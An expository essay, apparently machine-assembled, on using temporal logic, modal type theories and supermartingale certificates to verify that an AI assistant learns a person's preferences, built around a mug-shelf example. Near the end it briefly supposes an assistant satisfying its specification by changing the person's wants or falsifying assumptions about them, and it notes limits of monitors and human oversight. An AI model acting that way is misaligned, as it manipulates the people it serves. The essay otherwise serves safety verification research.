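R is a parameter, so one definition covers many operators. If R relates each day to itself and all later days, □ᴿ means "always". If R relates runs that an agent cannot tell apart, □ᴿ is the knowledge operator K.

Theorem provers built for simple type theory can therefore handle modal logic without modification. *Automating Quantified Multimodal Logics in Simple Type Theory* (Benzmüller, 2009) tested this on textbook exercises. Two provers solved each of six valid problems in under half a second. An automated version of Isabelle took between 40 and 150 seconds on four of them and ran out of time on the other two. A program that searches for counterexamples found them for four of eight invalid formulas.

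One of the failures involved the formula □ᴿp → □ᴿ□ᴿp, which is false for some relations. The provers could not prove that such a relation exists, because the definitions allowed a universe with only one world, where every relation satisfies the formula. The search program found this oversight in 1.6 seconds. Benzmüller had also planned to cover temporal logics but left them for later.

A common language also lets us combine logics, as Benzmüller (2010) argued in *Simple Type Theory as Framework for Combining Logics*. The formula ◇□K fit, for example, needs operators for both time and knowledge. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) applies the approach to deontic logics, whose operators express obligation and permission. Its framework, LogiKEy, lets designers experiment with ethical and legal rules by writing them down and using existing provers and model finders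 to see what follows. Designers could then discover a conflict between two house rules before any assistant has to obey both.

*Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (Bilotta, 2025) describes HOLMS, a HOL Light library that uses deep embeddings and includes soundness and completeness proofs for the modal logics K, T, K4 and GL. K makes no assumption about R, T assumes that every world is related to itself, and K4 assumes that R is transitive. GL is the logic in which □p means "p is provable". HOLMS can also decide whether a formula is a theorem of one of these logics and construct a counterexample if it is not. None of the four is a temporal logic, although "always" obeys the characteristic laws of both T and K4.

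*LeanLTL* (Vin and Miller, 2025) presents a library for temporal logic proper. The library uses a shallow embedding, representing each formula as the set of finite or infinite traces that satisfy it. It also defines the usual LTL syntax as data and includes a proof that the translation from this syntax into trace sets is correct.

The shallow representation lets formulas contain arithmetic. In ordinary LTL, "the distance to the car is below 100" is an atomic statement with no internal structure, so one cannot prove within LTL that it will eventually be true, even given that the distance is either zero or falls by at least 1 at each step. Vin and Miller prove in a few lines that a number that starts at 5 and is squared at every step is always at least 5. In a longer example, they state rules for two traffic lights and the cars that arrive at them. One rule is that when no cars are waiting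 at the green light, the other light turns green instead. From these rules they prove that exactly one light is green at any time and that each is green infinitely often, which is a recurrence property like □◇fit.

These proofs are about descriptions of a system, not the program itself. *Structural Temporal Logic for Mechanized Program Verification* (Ioannidis, Zakowski et al., 2025) presents ticl, a logic in Rocq for reasoning about programs directly and building long proofs out of proofs about parts of a program. Programmers have been able to do this for decades with safety properties. Liveness is harder, partly because "always" is a greatest solution and "eventually" a least one, so a proof of "always eventually" needs two different kinds of induction, one inside the other. Ticl has a library of 50 lemmas that contain more than 20,000 lines of such reasoning, so users don't have to repeat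 it. Some type theories instead build time into the types themselves.

Their main example is a scheduler that repeatedly takes the first thread from a queue, runs it, and puts it at the back. The claim is that every thread runs infinitely often. Proving this is the same problem as showing that the assistant rotating through the shelves satisfies □◇fit.

To prove that a loop eventually reaches a goal in ticl, the user supplies an invariant and a ranking function, which assigns a whole number to each state. Every pass through the loop must either reach the goal or end with the invariant still true and the number smaller. Because a whole number cannot keep decreasing forever, the loop eventually reaches the goal. For the scheduler, the number is the thread's position in the queue. A second rule extends "eventually" to "always eventually" if every pass ends and preserves the invariant. The definitions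 and proofs for this example take about 500 lines.

Ioannidis and colleagues also proved that two processes with shared memory never read data above their security level, and that processes arranged in a ring eventually elect a leader if no process or message fails. The operators in ticl follow CTL, so ticl has no direct equivalent of ◇□fit. The closest formula is AF AG fit, which means that every branch reaches a day after which no possible future contains a wrong shelf. This is stronger, but the assistant that rules out shelves satisfies it whenever it satisfies ◇□fit on every run, because it never leaves the right shelf.

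### A proof for the shelves

The assistant as described does not satisfy ◇□fit, because of the silent run. We therefore need an assumption about the person:

□◇¬fit → □◇corrected

The fairness assumption is that if the mugs are wrong on infinitely many days, the person objects on infinitely many days. It sets no deadline for objecting and allows the person to overlook any finite number of mistakes.

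For the ranking argument, we count the wrong shelves that the assistant has not yet ruled out. In the Lean statement of the theorem, `left i` is this number on day i:

```
theorem settles (left : Nat → Nat) (fit corrected : Nat → Prop)
    (drop : ∀ i, corrected i → left (i + 1) < left i)
    (keep : ∀ i, left (i + 1) ≤ left i)
    (fair : (∀ i, ∃ j, i ≤ j ∧ ¬ fit j) →
            (∀ i, ∃ j, i ≤ j ∧ corrected j)) :
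    ∃ i, ∀ j, i ≤ j → fit j
```

We first have to show that the assistant satisfies `drop` and `keep`. The person objects only to wrong shelves, and the assistant uses only shelves it has not ruled out, so every correction removes one wrong shelf from the count. The count never rises, because the assistant rules shelves out permanently.

Three shelves are wrong at the start, so no run contains more than three corrections, and □◇corrected is false. By the fairness assumption, □◇¬fit must be false too. So there are only finitely many wrong days, which is what ◇□fit means.

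The same proof works for any finite number of shelves. It also works for an infinite row of shelves if we count only the wrong ones that the assistant would try before the right one. Unlike the number in ticl's loop rule, our count doesn't fall on every pass, since the assistant may use a wrong shelf for many passes before the count falls by one. The fairness assumption rules out an endless wait.

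On this assistant's runs, the assumption is equivalent to the conclusion, ◇□fit, because □◇corrected is always false and the assumption therefore holds exactly when □◇¬fit is false. The proof is still useful because the assumption describes how a person responds to mistakes, which somebody could investigate without knowing how the assistant works. The assumption also does not guarantee success for other assistants, such as the one that rotates through the shelves.

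### When a fairness assumption hides a safety claim

A fairness assumption should exclude only runs on which something is put off for ever. A badly chosen one can exclude accidents too.

Suppose an heirloom stands on the table, and let "admired" be true on days when the person shows it, in one piece, to a guest. A designer who knows how much the person enjoys this might assume □◇admired. This assumption is false on every run where harm occurs, because a broken heirloom stays broken. It therefore lets us prove □¬harm for any assistant, even one that handles the heirloom carelessly. The assumption looks harmless because it is a liveness property by Alpern and Schneider's definition.

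Alpern and Schneider's test does not detect the problem because it allows any continuation of a finite history, including one in which the heirloom mends itself. We need a test that uses only continuations the system's rules allow. The rules and the assumption are machine closed if every finite history that obeys the rules has some continuation that obeys both.

If the rules and the assumption are machine closed, the assumption cannot help to prove any safety property that the rules don't already guarantee. If a run that follows the rules violates a safety property, it does so after some finite history. Machine closure lets us extend that history to a run that follows the rules and satisfies the assumption, and this run also violates the property.

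The assumption about corrections passes this test in the original model. Whatever has happened so far, the person could object on each wrong day from now on, and after at most three objections the mugs would be right for good. The assumption fails the test if we extend the model so that the person can move out and never speak to the assistant again. If they leave while the mugs are on shelf 1, no continuation satisfies the assumption. In this larger model, the assumption therefore implies the safety claim that the person never leaves for good while the shelf is wrong.

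We can avoid this by writing the assumption in terms of when a correction is possible instead of when one is needed:

□◇possible → □◇corrected

Here "possible" is true on days when the model allows the person to object. Any history can be continued with an objection on every such day, so this assumption is always machine closed. The proof now fails, as it should, because the assumption is true and ◇□fit is false on the run where the person leaves too early.

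Designers who rely on a fairness assumption should prove machine closure as a separate theorem, because checking that the assumptions are consistent is not enough. A consistency check would rule out □◇corrected for this assistant, since no run satisfies it and every formula would follow from it. The same check would not rule out □◇admired, which is consistent. Benzmüller began his experiments with a consistency check, and the search program confirmed in 0.7 seconds that his definitions had a model.

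### Corrections that come by chance

We could assume that the person objects with probability 0.2 on each wrong day, whatever happened before, instead of assuming that they object infinitely often if needed. Let V be five times the number of wrong shelves not yet ruled out. On a wrong day, V falls by 5 with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays the same, so it falls by 1 on average. On a right day, it does not change.

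V starts at 15 and cannot become negative. Each wrong day lowers it by 1 on average, so the expected number of wrong days is at most 15. A quantity with a finite average is finite with probability 1, so ◇□fit holds with probability 1. Computer scientists say that it holds almost surely but not surely, because it fails on the silent run.

V is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never greater than its present value. Such a quantity serves as a certificate that others can check without simulating any runs of the system. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) gives the first supermartingale certificates for all ω-regular properties, which include all LTL properties.

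They express each property by means of Streett pairs. A Streett pair (A, B) consists of two sets of states, and a run satisfies it if the run visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. Several of the formulas about mugs are single pairs:

| Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| ◇□fit | wrong days | no days |
| □◇fit | all days | right days |
| □◇¬fit → □◇corrected | wrong days | days with a correction |
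| □◇change ∨ ◇□fit | wrong days | days when the wanted shelf changes |

A certificate for a pair is a function V from states to non-negative numbers. On days in A but not in B, its expected value must fall by at least some fixed ε > 0. On days in B, its expected value may rise by at most a fixed M. On all other days, it must not rise. Abate and colleagues prove that the system then satisfies the pair with probability 1. If a run visited A infinitely often and B only finitely often, V would have to keep falling on average after the last visit to B, but V cannot go below zero. More complicated formulas need an automaton that keeps track of the run, and one certificate for each of the automaton's pairs.

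The last row of the table is the claim for people who change their minds, and it shows why B is useful. Take the assistant that forgets past corrections and moves to the next shelf each time. Let V be five times the number of moves from the shelf in use to the shelf the person wanted the day before. On a wrong day without a change of mind, V falls by 1 on average, as before. After a change of mind, V may jump by up to 15, which the rule permits. So with probability 1, either the person never stops changing their mind or the mugs end up in the right place for good.

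Earlier certificates could prove "infinitely often" or "eventually always" separately, but not a disjunction in which neither half is certain. Abate and colleagues illustrate this with a process that starts at 0 and tosses a coin to decide whether to count up through the positive numbers or down through the negative odd numbers. With probability 1, the process is either even infinitely often or negative from some point on, but each half has probability only ½. Their certificate is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even numbers.

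They also automate the search for certificates. The user chooses a template, such as "V is a linear function of the state", and a solver looks for suitable coefficients. It can look for a controller at the same time. In one test, a room loses heat to its surroundings, and its temperature, which is the state, fluctuates at random. The program took about four seconds to find a controller and a proof that the temperature eventually stays within 3 degrees of 295 kelvin. All eleven tests finished in under 30 seconds, though the systems were small. If a certificate of the chosen form exists, the algorithm will find it, but Abate and colleagues leave open which systems have a certificate at all.

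An assistant can find the right shelf with probability 1 even when there is no certificate for ◇□fit. Suppose the person gradually loses patience with correcting it, and their chance of objecting on the nth day on a wrong shelf is 1/(n + 1), so ½ on the first day, ⅓ on the second, and so on. The probability that they have said nothing after n days is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero, so the assistant finds the right shelf with probability 1. But the expected wait is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is infinite. A certificate for ◇□fit always puts a finite bound on the expected number of wrong days, so none can exist here.

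If the person's patience runs out faster, the claim itself becomes false. If the chances of an objection on successive wrong days are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability that the person never objects to a given wrong shelf is 1/2. So it is not enough that a correction is possible, or even has positive probability, on every wrong day. The original argument works if that probability stays above some fixed positive number, however small.

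The bound of 15 days also gives little information about unlucky households. By itself, it implies only that the chance of more than 150 wrong days is below one in ten, while the actual chance is about two in a trillion. Abate and colleagues named quantitative verification, which bounds probabilities other than 1, as a next step. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) addresses that problem, and *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) is another later paper in this line of work.

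### What the proof takes on trust

If the kernel accepts a proof of `settles`, the theorem follows from its premises, but those premises may not be true of a particular kitchen. `drop` and `keep` are the assumptions that the assistant remembers which shelves it has ruled out and never uses them again. `fair` is an assumption about the person. The word "fit" has to mean that the mugs are where the person wants them, and no proof assistant can check that it does.

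Software verification can reduce the gap between the assistant and its description. Programs written for ticl can be turned into executable code. In *Refinement Proofs in Rust Using Ghost Locks*, Bílý, Pereira and colleagues (2023) work with existing Rust code. They deeply embed LTL formulas in a verifier and connect them to obligations, duties that a part of the program takes on and must eventually carry out. They used the method to verify a simplified version of Memcached, a widely used caching system, but they have to trust a description of what the unverified library functions for sending and receiving messages do.

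If the assistant runs on a neural network, there may be no line of code that stops it from returning to a shelf it has ruled out. A designer could keep the list of shelves in a small conventional program that overrides the network's choice. `drop` and `keep` would then be provable facts about that program.

Nobody can verify the person in this way. The 0.2 is an input to the proof, and if the real probability is 0.02, the bound on the expected number of wrong days is 150. Accidental objections are a worse problem. Suppose the person has a one in a thousand chance of objecting by accident on each day when the mugs are right. Such an accident eventually happens with probability 1, and the assistant then permanently rules out the right shelf, so the probability of ◇□fit is 0 in this household. The theorem `settles` is still correct, but its premise `drop` is false here, because a mistaken objection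 doesn't reduce the number of wrong shelves.

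## What do modal type theories add, and why is "eventually" hard for them?

In the Lean proof, the theorem `settles` is separate from the assistant's program, so somebody has to show that the program meets the theorem's premises. A modal type theory instead puts the claim about time into the program's type, so a program that passes the type checker needs no further proof of that claim. This works well for "always", but the most natural design for "eventually" accepts programs that never do anything, and researchers have had to repair it.

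### Types for time

A type describes the values an expression can have. A × B is the type of pairs with one value from A and one from B, A + B is the type of values from either A or B, and A → B is the type of functions from A to B. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a type is also a proposition, and a program of that type is a proof of it. For example, a function of type A → B turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so it proves "if A, then B". Lean relies on this correspondence.

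Alan Jeffrey and Wolfgang Jeltsch independently discovered in 2012 that the correspondence extends to LTL, according to *Liveness in reactive programming with guarded recursion* (Bahr, Graulund and Møgelberg, 2020). Temporal formulas become types for reactive programs, such as servers and robot controllers, which keep responding to their surroundings. A program of type ○A supplies an A at the next step, and one of type □A supplies an A at every step. A program of type ◇A is an event that must deliver an A at some step.

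An embedding in Lean allows impossible assistants that use future input. A run there is a function on day numbers, so an assistant that turns the person's replies into a choice of shelves can look up tomorrow's reply today and move the mugs the day before each objection. With modal types, tomorrow's reply has type ○Reply, and no general function turns a ○Reply into a Reply today. The type checker therefore guarantees causality, meaning that a program's output never depends on future input. It also guarantees productivity, meaning that the program can compute each day's output in finite time. Users of the Lean embedding would have to state and prove causality for each assistant.

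"Always" guarantees can be specific. Williams and Stay (2021) show how to derive a type system from the definition of a programming language. One of their types contains the processes that can receive messages on approved channels and on no others, and that keep this property after each message. They call it a compile-time firewall because the check happens before the program runs.

### Guarded recursion

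A program that runs forever usually refers to itself. We can write the assistant that rotates through the shelves as

```
rotate s = s :: rotate (next s)
```

where `::` puts today's shelf in front of the shelves for all later days. The definition works because it produces today's shelf before it needs `rotate` again. A definition such as `stuck s = stuck s` would never choose a shelf, even for day 0.

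The later operator ▷, which Hiroshi Nakano introduced in 2000, lets a type checker distinguish the two. ▷A is the type of an A that becomes available one step from now. A stream of As is an A today together with a stream that becomes available tomorrow:

Str(A) ≅ A × ▷Str(A)

Guarded recursion is the rule

(▷A → A) → A

which means that anyone who defines an A may assume that they will have that same A one step from now. `rotate` uses itself only from tomorrow on, so the checker accepts it. `stuck` needs itself today, so the checker rejects it. *Sequent Calculus in the Topos of Trees* (2015) traces Nakano's idea to provability logic, where Löb's theorem has the same form.

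*First steps in synthetic guarded domain theory* (2012) models guarded recursion with a mathematical structure known as the topos of trees. In this model, a type X is a sequence of sets X(1), X(2), X(3) and so on. *Denotational semantics of recursive types in synthetic guarded domain theory* (2018) explains X(n) as the type as it looks to someone with n computation steps to reason about it. For streams of shelves, X(n) is the set of lists of n shelves. A map from each set to the one before it forgets the last step, here by dropping the last shelf. The operator ▷ shifts everything by one stage:

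▷X(1) = a set with one element

▷X(n + 1) = X(n)

With only one step available, we cannot see anything that arrives later, so all later values look the same.

The model shows why guarded recursion is safe. At stage 1, a function from ▷A to A takes the single element of ▷A(1) to some element of A(1). At stage 2, it takes that element to an element of A(2), and so on. The function determines the element at every stage, so every guarded definition has exactly one solution.

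### How "eventually" becomes true of everything

Propositions in this model have stages too. One that holds at a stage also holds at all earlier stages, so its truth value is simply the number of stages at which it holds, which may be infinite. *The Guarded Lambda-Calculus* (2016) identifies truth values with such numbers: false is zero, true is infinity, and the value of "p and q" is the smaller of the two values. The operator ▷ adds one, because ▷p always holds at stage 1, and it holds at stage n + 1 if p holds at stage n. Writing ▷ⁿ for n copies of ▷, we get:

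| Claim | Stages at which it holds |
|---|---|
| false | none |
| ▷ false | 1 |
| ▷▷ false | 1 and 2 |
| ▷ⁿ false | 1 to n |
| there is an n with ▷ⁿ false | all |

The last row holds in the model because we can choose a large enough n at each stage, even though no single n works at all stages.

The obvious definition of "eventually p", "there is an n with ▷ⁿ p", is true for every p, because ▷ⁿ false implies ▷ⁿ p. It holds when p is "the mugs are on the right shelf", but also when p is "0 = 1".

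An overseer's monitor has a related problem, because it cannot refute ◇fit after any finite number of days. In the model, a claim is true if it holds at every finite stage, so the model can describe only safety properties of runs. Its closest approximation to a liveness property is the smallest safety property containing that property, which by Alpern and Schneider's definition is the set of all runs.

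The uniqueness of guarded definitions leads to the same result. "Eventually" should be the least solution of its day-by-day equation, but if the equation has only one solution, the least and the greatest are the same and the silent run is included. Bahr and colleagues define a type of events by

Ev(A) ≅ A + ▷Ev(A)

so that an event either delivers an A today or is still an event tomorrow. At stage n, an element of Ev(A) is either an A on one of the first n days or "still waiting". One element is still waiting at every stage, and guarded recursion defines it in a line:

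```
never = wait never
```

Iris, a widely used logic in Rocq for verifying programs, interprets propositions in the same stage-by-stage way. *A Higher-Order Logic for Concurrent Termination-Preserving Refinement* (2017) explains that a claim about a program at stage n means only that the program runs safely for its first n steps and, if it finishes within them, gives the right result. *Logical Relations on Display* (2026) proves a similar result for a small language with guarded recursion. It considers one limit of n steps at a time and has to allow for a program that is still running when it reaches the limit.

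*Transfinite Iris* (Spies, Gäher and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a bug that such logics, called step-indexed logics, miss. A programmer tries to speed up a function by storing its results, but the new version mistakenly calls itself where it should call the original, so it runs forever on every input. Existing step-indexed logics can still prove that the new version refines the original, because refinement in these logics only requires every result the new version returns to be correct, and it never returns one.

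A second example from the same paper shows why checking more stages doesn't help. One program picks a whole number n, runs for n steps and stops. The other runs forever. For every i, the first program has an execution that matches the first i steps of the second, so a stage-by-stage comparison always succeeds, even though only the first program stops. Similarly, an assistant that leaves the mugs on the wrong shelf forever would match the plan "wait some number of days, then move them" at every stage.

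Spies and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of what they call the existential property. A logic has this property if, whenever "there is an x with Φ(x)" is true in it, Φ(x) is true for some particular x. The claim "there is an n with ▷ⁿ false" is a counterexample.

"There is a shelf" keeps its ordinary meaning in a step-indexed logic, unlike "there is a day", because there are only finitely many shelves. Suppose that at every stage at least one of the four shelves satisfies Φ. Then some shelf satisfies Φ at infinitely many stages, and therefore at all of them, since whatever holds at a stage also holds at earlier ones. The 2017 paper uses an argument of this kind for programs with finitely many possible next steps.

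### Two kinds of delay

"Fair Reactive Programming" (Andrew Cave et al., 2014) avoids the problem by leaving guarded recursion out of its language. Least and greatest solutions can then differ, but programs that run forever become more cumbersome to write. Bahr and colleagues keep guarded recursion in a language called Lively RaTT by separating two kinds of delay, ○ and ▷. Both delay a value by one step, but only ▷ allows a definition to refer to itself. A program can turn any ○A into a ▷A, but in general not the reverse.

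The type A U B, "A until B", has two constructors:

now : B → A U B

wait : A → ○(A U B) → A U B

A program of type A U B can use `now` to return a B and finish, or `wait` to supply an A at the current time step and another value of type A U B at the next. The type ◇A is 1 U A, where 1 is the type with a single value. The definition `never = wait never` no longer type-checks at ◇A, because guarded recursion makes `never` available under ▷, but `wait` requires it under ○.

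Bahr and colleagues prove that every program of type A U B produces finitely many As and then a B. In the proof, each value of type A U B has a bound on how many more times it can use `wait`. Each use lowers the bound, which cannot fall forever, just like the count in `settles`. But this bound, unlike that count, can start at ω, the first ordinal number after all the finite ones, so the type sets no deadline in advance.

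The model also has stages beyond the finite ones, where the two delays differ. At stage ω, ▷A requires only that the value behave as an A at each earlier stage. ○A requires it to behave as an A at stage ω itself, which includes meeting requirements that cannot be tested at any finite stage.

Suppose the assistant asks which shelf the person wants, and the person may or may not answer. The answer has type Ev(Shelf), the type of events that may never occur. No general program turns an Ev(Shelf) into a ◇Shelf, but this one, shown without some of its bookkeeping, turns it into a ◇(1 + Shelf):

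```
timeout 0       (now a)  = now (answer a)
timeout 0       (wait e) = now noAnswer
timeout (n + 1) (now a)  = now (answer a)
timeout (n + 1) (wait e) = wait (delay (timeout n (adv e)))
```

In the last line, `delay` postpones a computation until tomorrow, and `adv e` is the event `e` as it will be then. The line moves `e` from one kind of delay to the other, which the type system allows only for certain types of data, including simple ones like shelves. The guarantee depends on a deadline. If n is 7, the program waits at most seven days and then delivers either a shelf or the message that no answer came.

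The type of servers in the same language corresponds to the response formula □(request → ◇response):

Server ≅ ▷Server × (Request → ◇Response × ▷Server)

At each step, a server receives at most one request. If it receives none, it continues as a server. If it receives one, it must also eventually respond. Another type, Fair(A, B), contains streams with infinitely many As and infinitely many Bs. The checker accepts a scheduler of this type that alternates between two streams, but not one that ignores the second. The special case Live(A), which is Fair(1, A), allows gaps but requires infinitely many As, so it corresponds to □◇.

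These guarantees hold for every sequence of inputs, so a program of type Str(Reply) → ◇Shelf must deliver a shelf even if every reply is blank. If the assistant depends on an answer, its type has to be something like ◇Answer → ◇Shelf. The fairness assumption that an answer eventually comes is then part of the type, where anyone who uses the program can see it. If the answer has only type Ev(Answer), a program can still wait for it, but the result has type Ev(Shelf) and may never arrive.

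### Stages beyond the finite ones

Spies and colleagues repair Iris by using ordinals for its stages. Stage ω comes after every finite stage, so ▷ⁿ false fails there for every n. "There is an n with ▷ⁿ false" therefore fails there too, as it should.

The same idea restores the existential property in general. Suppose Φ(x) is false for every x, so each Φ(x) fails at some stage. If all stages are finite, there may be no stage by which every Φ(x) has failed. With enough ordinals, there is always such a stage, and "there is an x with Φ(x)" fails there. A proof inside the logic that such an x exists therefore guarantees that Φ(x) is true for some x. Spies and colleagues use this to prove that programs terminate, and that an optimized program terminates whenever the original does. They checked their work, including the example about stored results, in Rocq.

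The new model loses two useful rules for ▷, as *Modular termination verification with a higher-order concurrent separation logic (Intermediate report)* (2022) notes. One let a proof replace "later, there is an x" with "there is an x such that, later". The claim "later, there is an n with ▷ⁿ false" holds at stage ω, because the part after "later" holds at every finite stage. But no n satisfies ▷▷ⁿ false at stage ω, so the rule fails.

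Transfinite Iris leaves liveness for concurrent programs to future work. It does not cover programs whose threads wait for one another and rely on a fair scheduler, as Fasse and Jacobs (2023) point out in *A flexible specification approach for verifying total correctness of fine-grained concurrent modules*. Fairis, a separate extension of Iris, does handle fair scheduling.

Ioannidis and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies to an assistant that runs forever. The nested inductions that ticl uses for "always eventually" have no counterpart in Iris or Transfinite Iris, which have only a single index to count down. A larger index is enough to prove "this program finishes", but □◇fit requires the mugs to be right again and again. However, ticl lacks Iris's methods for reasoning separately about different parts of memory, and Ioannidis and colleagues suggest combining the two.

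In type theory, *Multi-clocked Guarded Recursion Beyond ω* (2025) makes a similar repair. It uses a version of guarded recursion in which each ▷ belongs to a clock, and a statement about all clocks describes a complete infinite object instead of its finite stages. The problem with "eventually" then becomes whether the quantifiers can be swapped, so that if there is an x for each clock, a single x works for every clock. The paper shows how the choice of ordinal for the stages can make this swap valid for certain kinds of x.

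### Streams that may have gaps

Some useful programs are productive only if their input satisfies a liveness property. For example, an overseer might run a program that reads the assistant's daily record and prints only the days when the mugs were right. It keeps printing forever exactly when □◇fit is true. Programmers call this kind of program a filter, and Riba and Stern use it as their main example. An earlier type system that Riba co-developed, based on guarded recursion, could not accept a filter because a filter may stop producing output.

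Riba and Stern therefore allow streams with undefined places, and treat an infinite stream as the limit of approximations in which only finitely many places have values. They observe that logics derived from such models usually cover only safety properties. To go further, they use geometric logic, which allows an "or" with infinitely many alternatives. "Eventually p" can then be

p ∨ ○p ∨ ○○p ∨ …

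and a stream satisfies it only if a particular one of these alternatives holds. Their translation into geometric logic follows the rounds of approximation that compute least and greatest solutions, so it keeps the two apart. It is precise enough to prove that a filter applied to a complete stream with infinitely many matches produces a complete stream.

The translation covers LTL formulas without negation, which include □◇fit and ◇□fit. If a formula contains negation, the set of streams that satisfy it may lack the topological structure the method needs. Riba and Stern describe the work as a preliminary step towards a type system for a language that allows programs such as filters.

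### Truth as a set of time intervals

In temporal type theory, which Patrick Schultz and David Spivak set out in a 2019 book, a proposition's truth value is the set of time intervals throughout which it holds. *Temporal Landscapes*, by Fong, Speranzon and Spivak, explains the theory for readers who want to describe robots and other autonomous systems, and calls such a set of intervals a temporal landscape. If a landscape contains an interval, it must also contain every shorter interval inside it and some slightly longer interval around it.

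In one of their examples, three agents visit a room that has a warning light. Agent A is there from time 0 to 3, B from 2 to 4, and C from 5 to 6. Let "occupied" mean that A, B or C is in the room. The landscape of "occupied" contains an interval if a single agent is in the room throughout it. The room is never empty between 1.5 and 3.5, but the landscape doesn't contain that interval, because A leaves before it ends and B arrives after it begins.

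Double negation can express the other meaning. "Not occupied" holds on an interval if "occupied" holds on no interval inside it, which here is true only between 4 and 5. "Not not occupied" holds on every interval that has no such gap, including the one from 1.5 to 3.5. The difference matters if two flashes of the light together mean danger. If the light flashes at 1.5 and 3.5, somebody is in the room the whole time between the flashes, but nobody sees both. For the same reason, continuous human oversight of an AI system does not guarantee that any one person sees a whole pattern of behaviour.

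Temporal type theory has real-valued time and types for continuously changing quantities, and uses ordinary connectives and quantifiers instead of special temporal operators. Fong and colleagues argue that developers could easily adapt proof assistants such as Lean to it, because its base language is standard higher-order logic.

Intervals alone don't solve the problem with "eventually". "The mugs are right at some point during this interval" can't be a truth value, because it may hold for a week but not for each day of the week. A designer can instead use "every wrong day is followed by a correction within seven days", which is false only on intervals long enough to contain a violation. Without the seven-day limit, no bounded interval contains a violation, so the claim is true on all of them. Fong and colleagues state that all of LTL can be embedded in temporal type theory, so the theory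 can express ◇ in another way. But they note that LTL assumes a kind of omniscience, since a statement's truth at one moment can depend on what happens much later.

### What ARIA wanted from such a language

Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the British public funder ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency), aims to verify AI systems against mathematical models of the world. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) summarizes a two-day meeting about the programme's theory, held in Birmingham that March. The organizers wanted a single language in which people and AI assistants could describe real-world dynamics, goals, safety properties and neural controllers. They considered existing modelling languages such as Modelica inadequate for probabilistic models of real systems, and even less adequate for proving that a neural controller meets a probabilistic specification.

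The meeting also discussed how such a language might connect to machine learning. Ideally, a verifier would be differentiable, meaning that small changes to a controller would give small, measurable changes in how close it is to passing. Developers could then train controllers to be verifiable. The meaning of "eventually" would be critical, because under the collapsed version a controller that did nothing would get a perfect score.

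The report says the most critical feature to model is the probability that a system reaches a given state, when that probability is itself known only imprecisely. This is manageable for the mugs, because the supermartingale argument needs only a lower bound on the person's daily chance of objecting to a wrong shelf. For larger systems, ARIA wanted specifications and proofs that people could assemble from parts. It also wanted specifications that, like ◇□fit, require more than reaching a state.

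Much of this was unsolved. One group discussed a mathematical framework for modal logics with probabilistic temporal specifications. The participants estimated that defining time for systems that don't already have a time axis would take another three person-years. Somebody also asked whether temporal type theory could be extended to random behaviour, but no session took up the question. One obstacle is that the landscape for "p and q" depends only on the landscapes for p and for q, while the probability of "p and q" also depends on how p and q are related. The meeting ended with an emerging consensus on how to organize systems and specifications mathematically and a call for research proposals.

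### A type for learning what people want

None of the work on modal type theory discussed here states preference learning as a type. Lively RaTT can guarantee that a program delivers a shelf, but its types can't express that the shelf is the right one. That requires dependent types, which can refer to values. For example, Fit(w, s) could be the type of proofs that s is the shelf a person with wish w wants. Bahr and colleagues see Lively RaTT as a step towards a dependently typed language, so we can sketch what such a language might offer.

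The obvious type for ◇□fit is ◇Str(Fit), where Fit stands for a proof that today's shelf is right. A program of this type waits finitely many days and then supplies such a proof every day. Lively RaTT allows types of this shape, but this type requires more than the formula does, because the program must use `now` on some particular day and from then on be able to prove that the mugs are right, whatever input arrives.

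An assistant that learns only in the limit can't do this, because it may never have proof that its shelf is right. But if the person always objects within seven days, the program can wait 21 days and then use `now`, because the assistant can spend at most seven days on each of the three wrong shelves. ◇Str(Fit) is thus a type for conclusive learning. The theorem `settles` proves ◇□fit without a deadline by showing that there can't be infinitely many wrong days, but this proof doesn't provide a program for computing the day on which the assistant settles.

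For learning in the limit, we can turn the impossibility itself into a type:

Live(Wrong) → ◇0

Here 0 is a type with no values, so producing one would be a contradiction. A program of this type takes an endless supply of wrong days and reaches a contradiction after finitely many steps. To write it, we assume the person provides a function of type Live(Wrong) → Live(Corrected), which is the fairness assumption from `settles`. The program passes the wrong days to this function and waits for a fourth correction, which is a contradiction because only three shelves are wrong.

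The type works only because ◇ requires the program to finish. If we replaced ◇0 with Ev(0), the program `never` would have the result type, and every assistant would satisfy the specification.

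## Can a system satisfy the formula and still fail the people it serves?

A proof of ◇□fit guarantees only that the mugs will eventually be in the right place and stay there. The formula allows them to sit on the wrong shelf for any finite time first, and it doesn't restrict what happens to heirlooms. If the proof rests on an assumption about the person, the assistant may be able to make that assumption false. If "fit" depends on what the person wants, the assistant may be able to satisfy the formula by changing those wants instead of moving the mugs. Each failure can be repaired, but the repairs need stronger assumptions, outside help or a different kind of logic.

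### No deadline

The simplest repair is to set a deadline for "eventually". The bounded operator ◇≤k p means that p holds today or on one of the next k days. LTL can already express this by nesting the "next" operator ○. For example, ◇≤2 p is p ∨ ○(p ∨ ○p).

For the assistant that rules out shelves, a deadline for the mugs follows from a deadline for the person. Assume that every seven wrong days in a row contain a correction:

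□◇≤6(fit ∨ corrected)

As before, seven days on each of the three wrong shelves make at most 21 wrong days, and every day from day 21 on is right.

"At most 21 days are wrong" is a safety property, because a 22nd wrong day refutes it. A monitor can therefore return "false" for it but never "true". The assumption is also a safety property, so an overseer who sees a 22nd wrong day can check the record for seven silent wrong days in a row. If there were none, either the assistant broke its own rules or the person objected to the right shelf by mistake.

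Setting a time bound requires a stronger assumption, which may fail if the person goes away for a fortnight, and someone has to choose the bound in advance. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2007), in *From liveness to promptness*, point out that the right bound may depend on a system that doesn't exist yet, and that a large bound can make the specification very large too. Designers therefore write plain ◇ and tend to read it as "within some bound".

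A system can satisfy ◇□fit without a fixed deadline after which fit always holds. Suppose an assistant starts on the right shelf but may try another shelf on any one day before returning for good. ◇□fit holds on every run, but no k makes ◇≤k □fit true on every run, because the lapse may come after day k. This is a version of an example from Kupferman and colleagues, whose system has only three states. Each run has at most one wrong day, so limiting the number of wrong days does not set a deadline for the last one.

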